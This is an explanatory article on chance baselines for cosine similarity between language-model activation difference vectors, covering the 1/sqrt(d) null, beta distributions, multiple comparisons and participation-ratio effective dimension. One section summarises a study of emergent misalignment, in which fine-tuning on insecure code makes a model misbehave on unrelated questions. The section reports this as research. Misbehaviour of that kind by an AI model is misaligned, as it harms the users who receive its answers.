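# Chance levels for cosine similarity between activation difference vectors: the 1/sqrt(d) baseline and empirical null distributions

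## What are activation difference vectors, and why compare their directions?

An activation difference vector is the result of subtracting one set of a language model's internal activations from another. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, and its activations are the numbers it computes to make that prediction. Interpretability researchers, who study what those numbers represent, subtract activations because any single activation mixes many features, such as topic, language, position in the sentence, and the formatting of the prompt. If two texts differ in only one respect, subtracting their activations cancels much of what they share, and the resulting vector should mostly reflect that difference.

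Researchers who compute two activation difference vectors usually want to know whether the vectors point the same way. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions. Many scores are fairly close to zero, so researchers have to decide whether a score of 0.1 indicates a weak relationship or is typical of unrelated vectors.

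### The residual stream

Most of these activations come from the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers and keeps a running vector of *d* numbers at each token position. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing itself. It is the sum of the token's original embedding (the vector that represents the token before any layer has acted) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Within a layer, attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP works on each position separately.

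Because the stream is additive, a vector that a researcher adds at one layer carries forward to every later layer, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. The additive design also means, as Elhage and colleagues point out, that one could rotate the whole stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. Such a rotation changes the vectors' coordinates but preserves the angles between them, so angles are a natural thing to compare.

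The number *d* is the model's width. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) lists it for ten open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives it for its own two models, *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) for Google's Gemma 4 31B, and *GC-MoE K3* (2026) for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

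| Open model | Width *d* |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | 2,880 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5,376 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 |

Width is only loosely tied to size. GPT-OSS 120B has about fifteen times as many parameters as Llama 8B and a narrower stream.

Some of the newest models also depart from the design in which layers add to one running sum. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four vectors of width *d* at each position instead of one, mixes them between layers, and feeds each layer a weighted combination of them. In Kimi K3, each layer can draw selectively on earlier layers, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Each layer's input in DeepSeek-V4 is still a vector of *d* numbers, so subtraction still makes sense, but researchers have to specify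 which vector they used.

### Three kinds of difference

The simplest difference vector comes from a single contrastive pair of prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for honesty. Researchers take two copies of the prompt "Is the sky often blue?" and append "Yes" to one and "No" to the other. They record the residual stream at the answer token, at the same layer in both copies, and subtract the "No" vector from the "Yes" vector. The result presumably contains something about honesty, but it also contains the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" and whatever else is specific to a question about the sky.

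Averaging is the usual remedy. The difference in means is the mean activation over a set of inputs that show some property, minus the mean over a set that do not. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, write it as

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

where *H*⁺ holds the activations from the positive inputs and *H*⁻ those from the negative ones. The two sets need not match up one to one. When they do, the difference of the two means equals the mean of the pairwise differences, so people use the descriptions interchangeably. Quirks of individual prompts tend to average out, and anything that separates the two sets systematically stays in, whether or not the researcher meant it to.

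This recipe has many variations. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) combines every prompt pair with every question and averages the differences, one from each combination. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) takes the activation only at the last token before the model begins its reply. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a single positive prompt, "Tell me about" followed by a concept word, and subtracts the mean activation over 100 unrelated common nouns.

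Researchers often use the difference in means as a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. At a chosen layer, the activation *h* becomes *h* + α*w*, where *w* is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength. Wu and colleagues compared this with several other methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Prompting steered the models better than any other method, but methods like the difference in means were the best at detecting whether a concept was present in a text.

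A layer's contribution at one token is also a difference vector. It is the residual stream after the layer minus the residual stream before it, so it doesn't require a pair of contrasting texts. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares these contributions between layers to look for layers that reinforce or undo one another's contributions.

Researchers also subtract activations across models. They run the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower body of data), and the difference between the two activations reflects what the fine-tuning changed.

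### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Suppose a model's residual stream had only three dimensions. One pair of prompts gives activations (3, 1, 4) and (2, −1, 2), so the difference vector is *a* = (1, 2, 2). Another pair gives (5, 0, 3) and (3, 1, 1), so *b* = (2, −1, 2). The dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, is 1×2 + 2×(−1) + 2×2 = 4. The length of *a* is the square root of 1 + 4 + 4, which is 3, and the length of *b* is also 3. The cosine is therefore 4/(3×3), or about 0.44, and the angle between the vectors is about 64 degrees.

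Multiplying *b* by ten would make the dot product 40 and the length of *b* 30, so the cosine would still be 4/9. Researchers mostly want a measure that doesn't depend on length. In steering, the strength α sets the size of the push separately, and *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* rescales every vector for that reason. The square of the cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, about 20% in the example. At a cosine of 0.1, the share is 1% and the angle is 84 degrees, which would look perpendicular in a drawing.

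Researchers sometimes infer from a high cosine that two concepts share a direction. *VIAS* (2026), which is about steering a model towards several values at once, explains that if the vectors for two values lie along the same axis, reweighting them only changes how far the model is pushed along that axis. A cosine near zero suggests that the two values can be adjusted more or less independently.

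Researchers also use high cosines as evidence that a steering vector is stable. Braun and colleagues redrew the training examples for a steering vector and found that vectors built from 200 to 500 examples had cosines above 0.99 with each other. With 5 to 30 examples, the vectors varied so widely that the noise hid any real differences between types of prompt. When they kept the examples fixed and changed the style of prompt (adding instructions, say, or worked demonstrations), the cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors that pointed in different directions still steered about equally well.

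The same comparison can be made within a single dataset, by measuring how closely each pair's difference vector aligns with the average across all pairs. Braun (2025) calls this directional agreement in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the joint paper. Across 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions, those with higher directional agreement tended to have larger and more reliable steering effects. This result covers only one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and one style of question.

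A negative cosine means that two vectors point in partly opposite directions. Patrawala and colleagues averaged over roughly 100,000 tokens and found a cosine of about −0.2 between adjacent layers' contributions in five of the seven model families they examined. They interpret this as each layer partly reversing what the previous layer added.

The cosine similarity of 0.99 is clearly high, but the 0.07 is harder to interpret. Those two steering vectors may have almost nothing in common, or they may share a small but real component. To tell which, we need to know roughly what cosine similarities unrelated vectors have.

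### What counts as chance

A null distribution is the distribution a measurement would have if the relationship in question were absent. For example, a coin might come up heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the null distribution is the spread of counts that a fair coin would give. It has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation measures typical distance from the average. In a bell-shaped distribution like this one, about two thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. Sixty heads is two standard deviations above the average.

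The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 flips about 2.8% of the time, so the p-value for 60 heads is 0.028, or 0.057 if 40 or fewer heads also count as equally extreme. The calculation assumes the coin is fair, so the p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair.

Now suppose that the 100 results came from a machine that tosses ten coins and prints each outcome ten times. Fair coins still average 50 heads, but the standard deviation is now nearly 16 because the count moves in jumps of ten. A count of 60 heads only means that six of the ten coins came up heads, and ten fair coins give six or more heads 38% of the time. The same count is now almost no evidence against a fair coin, purely because the assumption about how chance works is different.

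It is not obvious what should count as an "unrelated" pair of activation difference vectors. The simplest assumption is that every direction in the *d*-dimensional space is equally likely. Chance cosines then average zero with a standard deviation of 1/sqrt(d), or about 0.016 at *d* = 4,096. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, which for a bell-shaped distribution gives a p-value below one in a billion.

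The alternative is to measure cosines between the model's own vectors. Patrawala and colleagues tried both approaches on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a width of 4,096. They had set a cosine of −0.1 as the cutoff for saying that one layer corrects another. If all directions are equally likely, that cutoff is about six standard deviations from zero. Then they paired each layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token, where there should be no correction. Those cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the theoretical figure, which put the cutoff only about three standard deviations from zero.

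A cosine three standard deviations from zero is still fairly unusual, but for some vectors a cosine of 0.1 is not unusual at all. The concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* come from Gemma 3 27B and have 5,376 dimensions, so if all directions were equally likely, a cosine of 0.1 would be more than seven standard deviations from zero. Across pairs of these vectors, however, the average cosine was 0.032 and the standard deviation was 0.281, which puts 0.1 only about a quarter of a standard deviation above the average. These pairs are not a clean null, because the concepts include words with related meanings and some of the spread must reflect those relationships.

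## Where does the 1/sqrt(d) baseline come from, and when is it correct?

The 1/sqrt(d) baseline comes from a short argument about symmetry. Suppose that a vector *v* is equally likely to point in any direction in *d* dimensions, and that *u* is some other vector. Cosine similarity ignores length, so we can scale both vectors to length 1, and the cosine is then just their dot product. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, works out its typical size in four steps:

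1. Rotate the coordinate axes until *u* lies along the first one, so that *u* = (1, 0, …, 0). Rotation preserves angles, and *v* is still equally likely to point anywhere.
2. The dot product of *u* and *v* is now *v*₁, the first coordinate of *v*.
3. The squares of the *d* coordinates of *v* add up to 1, because *v* has length 1. No axis is special, so every square has the same average, which must be 1/*d*.
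4. The vectors *v* and −*v* are equally likely, so *v*₁ averages zero.

When a quantity averages zero, its variance is the average of its square, which here is 1/*d*. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 1/sqrt(d). For Kopteva's 384-dimensional representations of social media posts, the standard deviation is 0.051, which corresponds to an angle about three degrees away from a right angle.

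How unusual a given cosine is depends heavily on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions the standard deviation is 0.58, and every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The cosine of 0.44 between the three-dimensional example vectors from earlier is therefore unremarkable, since a random direction would be at least that far from perpendicular 56% of the time. In 4,096 dimensions, 0.44 is 28 standard deviations from zero.

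### The full distribution

The standard deviation is enough for judging ordinary cosines. For very rare ones we need the shape of the whole distribution.

A simple way to produce a random direction is to draw *d* independent numbers *x*₁, …, *x*_d from the same bell curve centered on zero, because the resulting cloud of points looks the same from every side. The squared cosine with the first axis is then

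$$\cos^2 = \frac{x_1^2}{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2}$$

*High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order Gradient Descent on Smooth Functions* (2026), a paper on optimization, includes a short proof that this ratio follows a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$\cos^2 \sim \mathrm{Beta}\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{d-1}{2}\right)$$

Each squared number adds 1/2 to one of the two parameters. The square in the numerator gives the first parameter, 1/2, and the other *d* − 1 squares give the second, (*d* − 1)/2. The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, which is again 1/*d*.

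The signed cosine *z* has a probability density proportional to (1 − *z*²)^((*d* − 3)/2). For small *z*, 1 − *z*² is very nearly exp(−*z*²), so for large *d* the density is nearly proportional to exp(−*dz*²/2), a bell curve with variance 1/*d*. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the angles among many random vectors approach a bell curve as the dimension grows, and found the fit very close at just five dimensions.

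The approximation is therefore accurate enough for most purposes at the widths of language models. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, use it for search models with 768-dimensional outputs. At that width, three standard deviations is 0.108, and about 0.27% of random pairs have a cosine similarity above 0.108 or below -0.108.

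The bell curve gets less accurate far from zero, where it overstates the probability of large cosines. In 768 dimensions, the exact probability of a cosine beyond 0.2 in either direction is 2.2 in 100 million, while the bell curve gives about 3.0 in 100 million. At 0.5 the bell curve is too high by a factor of more than a million, but both probabilities are so small that the difference wouldn't change anyone's conclusion.

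### Typical and largest chance cosines

Researchers rarely compute just one cosine. Comparing 1,000 concept vectors with one another takes 499,500 cosines, and the largest of those will be well above the typical value even if every vector is random.

To see roughly how large, note that the probability of a chance cosine above some value *t* falls off like exp(−*dt*²/2). With *N* pairs, the expected number above *t* is about *N* times that. The expected number drops to one at

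$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

Among a million pairs of random directions at *d* = 4,096, the largest cosine similarity is expected to be about 0.08, more than five standard deviations from zero. Random directions would therefore explain a value of 0.08 if it was the top result of a million-pair search, but would be a very poor explanation if it came from a single planned comparison.

The table gives both figures for four widths. Luisto's *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (2025) lists the widths of GPT-2 and the Llama 2 models.

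| Width *d* | Example | Standard deviation, 1/sqrt(d) | Rough largest cosine among a million random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 small | 0.036 | 0.19 |
| 2,304 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.021 | 0.11 |
| 4,096 | Llama 2 7B | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| 5,120 | Llama 2 13B | 0.014 | 0.07 |

The rough formula slightly overestimates the largest chance cosine. At *d* = 4,096, the largest absolute value among a million chance cosines has a median of about 0.078. Cai and colleagues derived the limiting distribution for all pairs among *n* random vectors. They found that *d* times the largest squared cosine is about 4 ln *n* − ln ln *n*, plus a random term that doesn't grow with *n*. This agrees with the rough formula to leading order, since *n* vectors form about *n*²/2 pairs.

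The largest cosine we should expect by chance grows slowly with the number of pairs, because it depends on the logarithm of that number. At *d* = 4,096, going from a million pairs to a billion raises it only from 0.08 to 0.10. A 4,096-dimensional stream can hold roughly 100,000 random directions before we should expect even one pair to reach a cosine of 0.1.

Smaller searches also produce false alarms if the cutoff is loose. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds 2/sqrt(d). The cosine between two random directions exceeds that cutoff 2.3% of the time. One comparison at each layer of a 36-layer model, the depth of one model in that paper, would produce about 0.8 false alarms on average.

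Each neuron in an MLP reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another. In a much larger search, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compared the write direction of each neuron in GPT-2 small with the read direction of every neuron that could receive its output, about 623 million pairs. If the directions were random, the largest absolute cosine would have a median of 0.217 and a 95th percentile of 0.231. The rough formula gives 0.230.

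Most of the real pairs followed the chance curve closely. But random directions would give about 14 pairs beyond 0.2, and Wang counted 140,927. Random directions would essentially never reach 0.5, but 2,066 pairs did. The baseline is most useful in cases like this, where the bulk of the data confirms that the chance distribution is about right and the exceptions are far outside the range expected for even the largest of 623 million random pairs. However, these are directions in the model's weights, not differences between activations.

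### Only one of the two vectors has to be random

Kopteva's derivation and the one by Huang and colleagues start by assuming that both vectors are random, but the four steps only use the randomness of *v*. We could rotate any *u* onto the first axis and get the same distribution of the cosine, whether *u* is a steering vector built from 500 prompts, a row of a weight matrix or a list of zeros with a single 1. So the beta distribution holds exactly as long as one of the two vectors is uniformly random and independent of the other.

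This is an old result. Frankl and Maehara (1990), in *Some Geometric Applications of the Beta Distribution*, treat the more general case of the angle between a line and a random subspace of any dimension. A similar result holds for the correlation coefficient, which is the cosine between two variables' lists of values after subtracting each list's mean. Hogben (1968), in *The Distribution of the Sample Correlation Coefficient With One Variable Fixed*, derived its distribution when one variable's values are fixed. If the two variables are unrelated, the squared correlation also follows a beta distribution.

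The cosine has standard deviation 1/sqrt(d) even if the direction of *v* is not uniformly random, as long as *v* has mean zero and the same mean squared component along every direction. A vector of random signs, with each entry independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, meets this condition. Its cosine with (1, 0, …, 0) is always exactly 1/sqrt(d) or −1/sqrt(d), so the standard deviation is right but the distribution is nothing like a bell curve. Its cosine with a vector that has many entries of similar size does approximately follow a bell curve.

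The baseline also requires *u* and *v* to be chosen independently. Someone who picks *v* from many candidates because it best matches *u* has to use the distribution of the largest cosine instead.

The result also means that a common check, comparing a real steering vector with a few hundred random vectors, cannot show whether 1/sqrt(d) is right for a particular model. The standard deviation of the cosine similarities will be about 1/sqrt(d) for any model and any steering vector. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), for example, drew 320 random directions for Qwen3-14B and got 0.0141 against a theoretical 0.0140. This agreement does not show how two vectors taken from activations relate to each other.

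The baseline tests whether a vector behaves like an arbitrary direction relative to another one, not whether two activation-derived vectors are unrelated. Such vectors are not uniformly random, because they come from the same trained network and tend to lie along the directions it uses most. Their chance cosines depend on the effective dimension, the number of equally used dimensions that would give the same spread, which can be far smaller than *d*.

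Cai and colleagues in fact propose the angles between data points as a test of whether the points are spread evenly around a sphere. Applied to activations, a tiny p-value from the 1/sqrt(d) baseline may mean no more than that the activations are not spread evenly, which is hardly news for a trained network. Luisto's measurements of GPT-2 small's input embeddings, the vectors for individual tokens before any layer has acted, show how badly the assumption can fail. The average cosine over all pairs of tokens is 0.27. By the 1/sqrt(d) standard, the average pair of tokens is more than seven standard deviations from chance, and most pairs of tokens obviously have little to do with each other. (These are single vectors and not differences. Subtraction may remove some of what they share.)

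Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their models' outputs are not isotropic. They keep the three-standard-deviation line as a descriptive reference and add a second null distribution built from the data.

The assumption of random orientation does hold in untrained networks, because their weights are random. Wang scored pairs of attention heads with a generalization of the cosine whose square also averages 1/*d* under this assumption. In freshly initialized models, 2–3% of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above or below chance, compared with 70–89% in the trained versions.

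### A check with ten billion dimensions

The theoretical and measured chance levels also agree in a setting with far more dimensions than any residual stream. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Part of the study tests whether the first training step already pushes the model toward this misbehavior.

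Nadaf assembled 195 test cases for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, each pairing a question with one misaligned and one aligned answer. Three versions of the model that fine-tuning had made misaligned generated the candidate answers, and a judge model rated them as misaligned or aligned. For each case, Nadaf computed the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the model's preference for the misaligned answer, and took its cosine with the first training update. Under the usual optimizer, that update is almost exactly a list of plus and minus signs. Both vectors have one entry per trained parameter, so their dimension is on the order of 10^10. As a control, Nadaf replaced the training update with random signs.

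The cosines between the random signs and the 195 gradients had a standard deviation of 8.56 × 10⁻⁶. Setting that equal to 1/sqrt(*d*) and solving for *d* gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁰, which matches the number of trained parameters. The theory only requires the sign vector to be random, so it applies even though the gradients are nothing like random directions.

The 195 cosines averaged 2.86 × 10⁻⁶, with a 95% interval of 1.63 to 4.06 × 10⁻⁶, which excludes zero. This probably doesn't contradict the theory, because Nadaf used a single random vector for all the test cases and the gradients have a lot in common. Any small overlap between that vector and the gradients' common part would shift all 195 cosines the same way. The shift is only a third of a standard deviation, which is unremarkable for one random draw.

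The updates computed from real text had much larger cosines. For insecure code the average was 0.019, more than 2,000 times the standard deviation of the random control. In the same model's residual stream, which has 5,120 dimensions, a cosine of 0.019 between two vectors would be only 1.4 theoretical standard deviations from zero.

Such a huge margin over chance rules out the idea that the update is an arbitrary direction in parameter space. It says little about misalignment, because harmless text cleared the baseline just as easily:

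| First training step computed from | Average cosine with the gradients |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.019 |
| The same code, framed as teaching material | 0.018 |
| Secure code | 0.018 |
| Harmless chat | 0.024 |
| Insecure code with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.032 |
| Random signs | 0.000003 |

Harmless chat scored higher than insecure code, and the mismatched version scored higher still. Nadaf also compared the total parameter changes in the three misaligned models and found cosines of only about 0.003 to 0.004. Nadaf concludes that the absolute cosine is uninformative about misalignment, and leaves open what the shared part of these directions consists of.

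Nadaf's evidence about misalignment comes from comparing two updates on the same test case, which cancels the part they share. Insecure code scored 0.0014 higher than the same code framed as teaching material, and the difference was positive in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The difference is more than 160 standard deviations of the random-sign control, but Nadaf describes it as a small tilt on a large shared level.

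## How does concentration in a few dimensions widen the spread of chance cosines?

Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, because each spreads its length over thousands of axes and the small positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. If both vectors put half of their squared length into the same ten axes, their cosine depends mostly on ten overlaps, which cancel less completely, so cosines of 0.15 are common.

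### An exact formula for the average squared cosine

Suppose that *u* and *v* are independent vectors of length 1. Their cosine is *u*ᵀ*v*, so its square is *u*ᵀ*v* *v*ᵀ*u*. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, and moving the first factor of a product to the end doesn't change the trace. The squared cosine therefore equals tr(*uu*ᵀ*vv*ᵀ). Averaging over independent draws of *u* and *v* gives

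$$E[\cos^2] = \mathrm{tr}(M_1 M_2), \qquad M_1 = E[uu^\top], \quad M_2 = E[vv^\top]$$

This is exact for any two distributions, however lopsided, as long as *u* and *v* are independent.

Each matrix describes how one population's squared length is spread across directions. With the eigenvectors of *M*₁ as axes, *M*₁ is diagonal, and each diagonal entry (an eigenvalue) is the average share of *u*'s squared length along one axis. These shares add up to 1. If both populations have the same axes, the trace is the first population's share times the second's, summed over the axes.

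If either population has equal shares of 1/*d* along every axis, the trace is 1/*d* whatever the other population looks like. This explains the earlier result that only one of the two vectors has to be random.

If both vectors come from the same population, the trace is the sum of the squared shares. Since the shares add up to 1, this sum is smallest when they are all equal, which again gives 1/*d*. Any inequality raises the sum, and with it the average squared cosine. In four dimensions, equal shares give a sum of 0.25 and a typical cosine of 0.5, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a sum of 0.52 and a typical cosine of 0.72.

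When the two vectors come from different populations, the average squared cosine can fall below 1/*d*. Suppose that in 4,096 dimensions one population puts 90% of its squared length into 100 directions, and the other puts 90% into a different 100 directions at right angles to the first. Each spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the rest of the space. Two vectors from the same population then have a typical cosine of 0.090, nearly six times the 1/sqrt(*d*) baseline of 0.0156. Two vectors from different populations have a typical cosine of only 0.007. A cosine of 0.03 between the populations is therefore more than four standard deviations from zero, although the 1/sqrt(*d*) baseline would put it at only 1.9.

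Some components of trained networks overlap less than chance. Wang's score for pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small has the same trace form, with one matrix for what the earlier head writes and another for what the later head reads. On the channel through which one head's output affects what a later head copies, 65% of pairs scored at least two standard deviations below chance. Wang also tracked another family of models, Pythia, through training. Such pairs appeared there only after the first thousand steps, later than pairs that overlap more than chance, so the models seem to learn them. These are measurements of weights, so we can't infer from them how often activation differences also overlap less than chance.

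When the average cosine is zero, the effective dimension is the reciprocal of E[cos²]. (The next section covers nonzero averages.) For example, Patrawala and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.033 for cosines between layer contributions in Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to roughly 900 effective dimensions out of 4,096.

### The participation ratio

The trace formula needs the shares for vectors of length 1, but researchers more often have the covariance matrix *S* of the original vectors, whose eigenvalues are the variances along each axis. *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology* (Smith, Ortmann and colleagues, 2023) derives an approximation from *S*. Its vectors are also differences, which record how features such as gene expression change when cells are treated with a drug. Biologists use the cosine between two of these vectors to look for drugs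 that act alike.

For two independent vectors *a* and *b* with mean zero and the same covariance, the derivation has four steps:

1. Rotate the axes so that *S* is diagonal, with variances *s*₁, …, *s*_d.
2. The dot product is the sum of the products *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. Each product averages zero and has variance *s*ᵢ². Products on different axes are uncorrelated, so the dot product has variance Σ*s*ᵢ², which is tr(*S*²).
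3. The squared length of each vector averages Σ*s*ᵢ, which is tr *S*.
4. If the lengths don't vary much, we can replace both squared lengths by their average. The cosine is then roughly the dot product divided by tr *S*.

The standard deviation follows:

$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,S^2}}{\mathrm{tr}\,S} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,S^2}$$

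PR is the participation ratio, which *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. If *D* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly *D*. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes it but raises the matrix's rank to *D* + 1. The approximation has the same form as the 1/sqrt(*d*) baseline, with the participation ratio in place of *d*.

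The approximation is necessary because the cosine is a ratio of random quantities. Smith and colleagues explain that when the variances differ, the squared length of even a Gaussian vector is a weighted sum of squared random numbers, whose density has no known closed formula. In simulated data with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, they found a correlation of 0.9995 between predicted and measured variances. The test is less demanding than that figure suggests, because a correlation would not reveal a constant percentage error, and the participation ratio is typically about a quarter of the dimension when eigenvalues are drawn as theirs were. A model that uses 40 directions out of 4,096 is far outside the range they tested.

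### Half the variance in ten directions

Suppose that the difference vectors of a model with *d* = 4,096 have half of their variance spread equally over 10 directions and the other half spread equally over the remaining 4,086. Set the total variance to 1. Each of the ten large directions then has variance 0.05, and each of the others has about 0.00012. So

$$\mathrm{tr}\,S^2 = 10 \times 0.05^2 + 4086 \times \left(\frac{0.5}{4086}\right)^2 = 0.02500 + 0.00006$$

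The participation ratio is 1/0.02506, or about 40, so the approximate standard deviation is 0.158, ten times the 0.0156 given by 1/sqrt(d). The 4,086 small directions hold half of the variance but contribute only a quarter of one percent of tr(*S*²), because squaring makes their small variances negligible.

If the vectors are Gaussian, the exact standard deviation is 0.151, slightly lower than the 1/√40 ≈ 0.158 given by an effective dimension of 40. The vectors vary in length, and the unusually long ones are mainly those with large components along the ten high-variance directions. Dividing by length shrinks these vectors the most. As a result, the ten directions hold 50% of the variance but on average only 47.6% of a vector's squared length, and the effective dimension is 44.

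The correction goes this way for all elliptical distributions, which result from stretching a round distribution by different amounts along different axes. Dürre, Tyler and Vogel (2015) proved in *On the eigenvalues of the spatial sign covariance matrix* that, for these distributions, the eigenvalues of the unit-vector matrix *M* are closer together than those of the covariance matrix. In the example, the ratio between a large eigenvalue and a small one falls from 409 to 372. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also falls, so the participation ratio never overstates the effective dimension for these distributions. They also reduced the exact eigenvalues to a one-dimensional integral, which they could easily compute in 10,000 dimensions.

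In high dimensions, corresponding entries of the two matrices often differ by only about 1/sqrt(d) once both are scaled to a trace of *d*, according to the survey *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026). In the ten-direction example, however, the large entries on that scale are 205 for the covariance matrix and 195 for the unit-vector matrix. The gap remains because ten directions hold half the variance, so the lengths keep fluctuating however many small directions we add.

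A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero under the 1/sqrt(d) baseline, but only two thirds of a standard deviation from zero in this example. About half of all unrelated pairs would be at least that far from zero.

Researchers could instead transform the vectors so that the simple baseline holds. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) whitened 300-dimensional word vectors, and the cosines of 10,000 random pairs closely followed a normal distribution with variance 1/300. But whitening also magnifies directions that hardly vary, some of which may contain only noise. Smith and colleagues warn that adding pure-noise features narrows the spread of chance cosines without making real relationships easier to detect.

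### More examples per mean do not narrow the spread

Using more prompts doesn't narrow the spread of chance cosines, even though a mean over 500 prompts is much less noisy than a mean over 5. Suppose that the two sets of prompts don't really differ, so that the difference in means is pure sampling noise. If each set has *n* examples and covariance *S*, the difference in means has covariance 2*S*/*n*. Going from 5 examples to 500 divides every eigenvalue of this covariance by 100. This divides its trace by 100 and the trace of its square by 10,000, so the participation ratio stays the same. The chance vectors get ten times shorter, which doesn't affect their cosines.

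This is consistent with the near-perfect agreement that Braun and colleagues found between steering vectors built from hundreds of examples. Those vectors contained a real difference between the two sets, which stayed the same size while the noise around it shrank. Adding examples gives a better estimate of a real difference's direction, but it doesn't make unrelated directions more nearly perpendicular.

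The amount of scatter in a set of vectors and the number of directions it occupies are separate properties. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, asked 15 language models for metaphors about 12 topics and converted the answers to vectors. Answers about time were the least diverse of the 12 topics by average cosine between answers from the same model, but the most diverse by participation ratio. Most answers compared time to a river, and the small scatter around that shared answer went in many directions.

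Averaging can even widen the spread when a few examples have very long difference vectors. Suppose that 99% of a model's single-pair difference vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, and the other 1% are 30 times longer and point either way along one fixed axis. The cosine between two single vectors ignores their lengths, so the long ones have little effect, and the standard deviation at *d* = 4,096 is 0.019. A mean over 1,000 pairs weights each vector by its length. It will include about ten long vectors, which will usually determine its direction, and the standard deviation of the cosine between two such means is about 0.67. The example is contrived, but it shows why a chance distribution for difference-in-means vectors has to come from means over the same number of examples, not from single activations.

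### Estimating the effective dimension

One way to estimate the effective dimension is to compute the covariance matrix of a sample of difference vectors and take the participation ratio of its eigenvalues. The estimate is too low when the sample is small. Chun and colleagues found that, when a researcher has *P* vectors and records all of their coordinates, roughly

$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{\text{true value}}$$

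The reason is easiest to see for vectors of length 1, where the sample version of tr(*M*²) is the average squared cosine over all *P*² ordered pairs of vectors in the sample. *P* of those pairs match a vector with itself, so their cosine is always 1. These pairs add *P*/*P*² = 1/*P* to the average.

| Vectors in sample | Estimate if true value is 40 | Estimate if true value is 400 | Estimate if true value is 4,096 |
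|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 44 | 49 |
| 200 | 33 | 133 | 191 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 286 | 804 |

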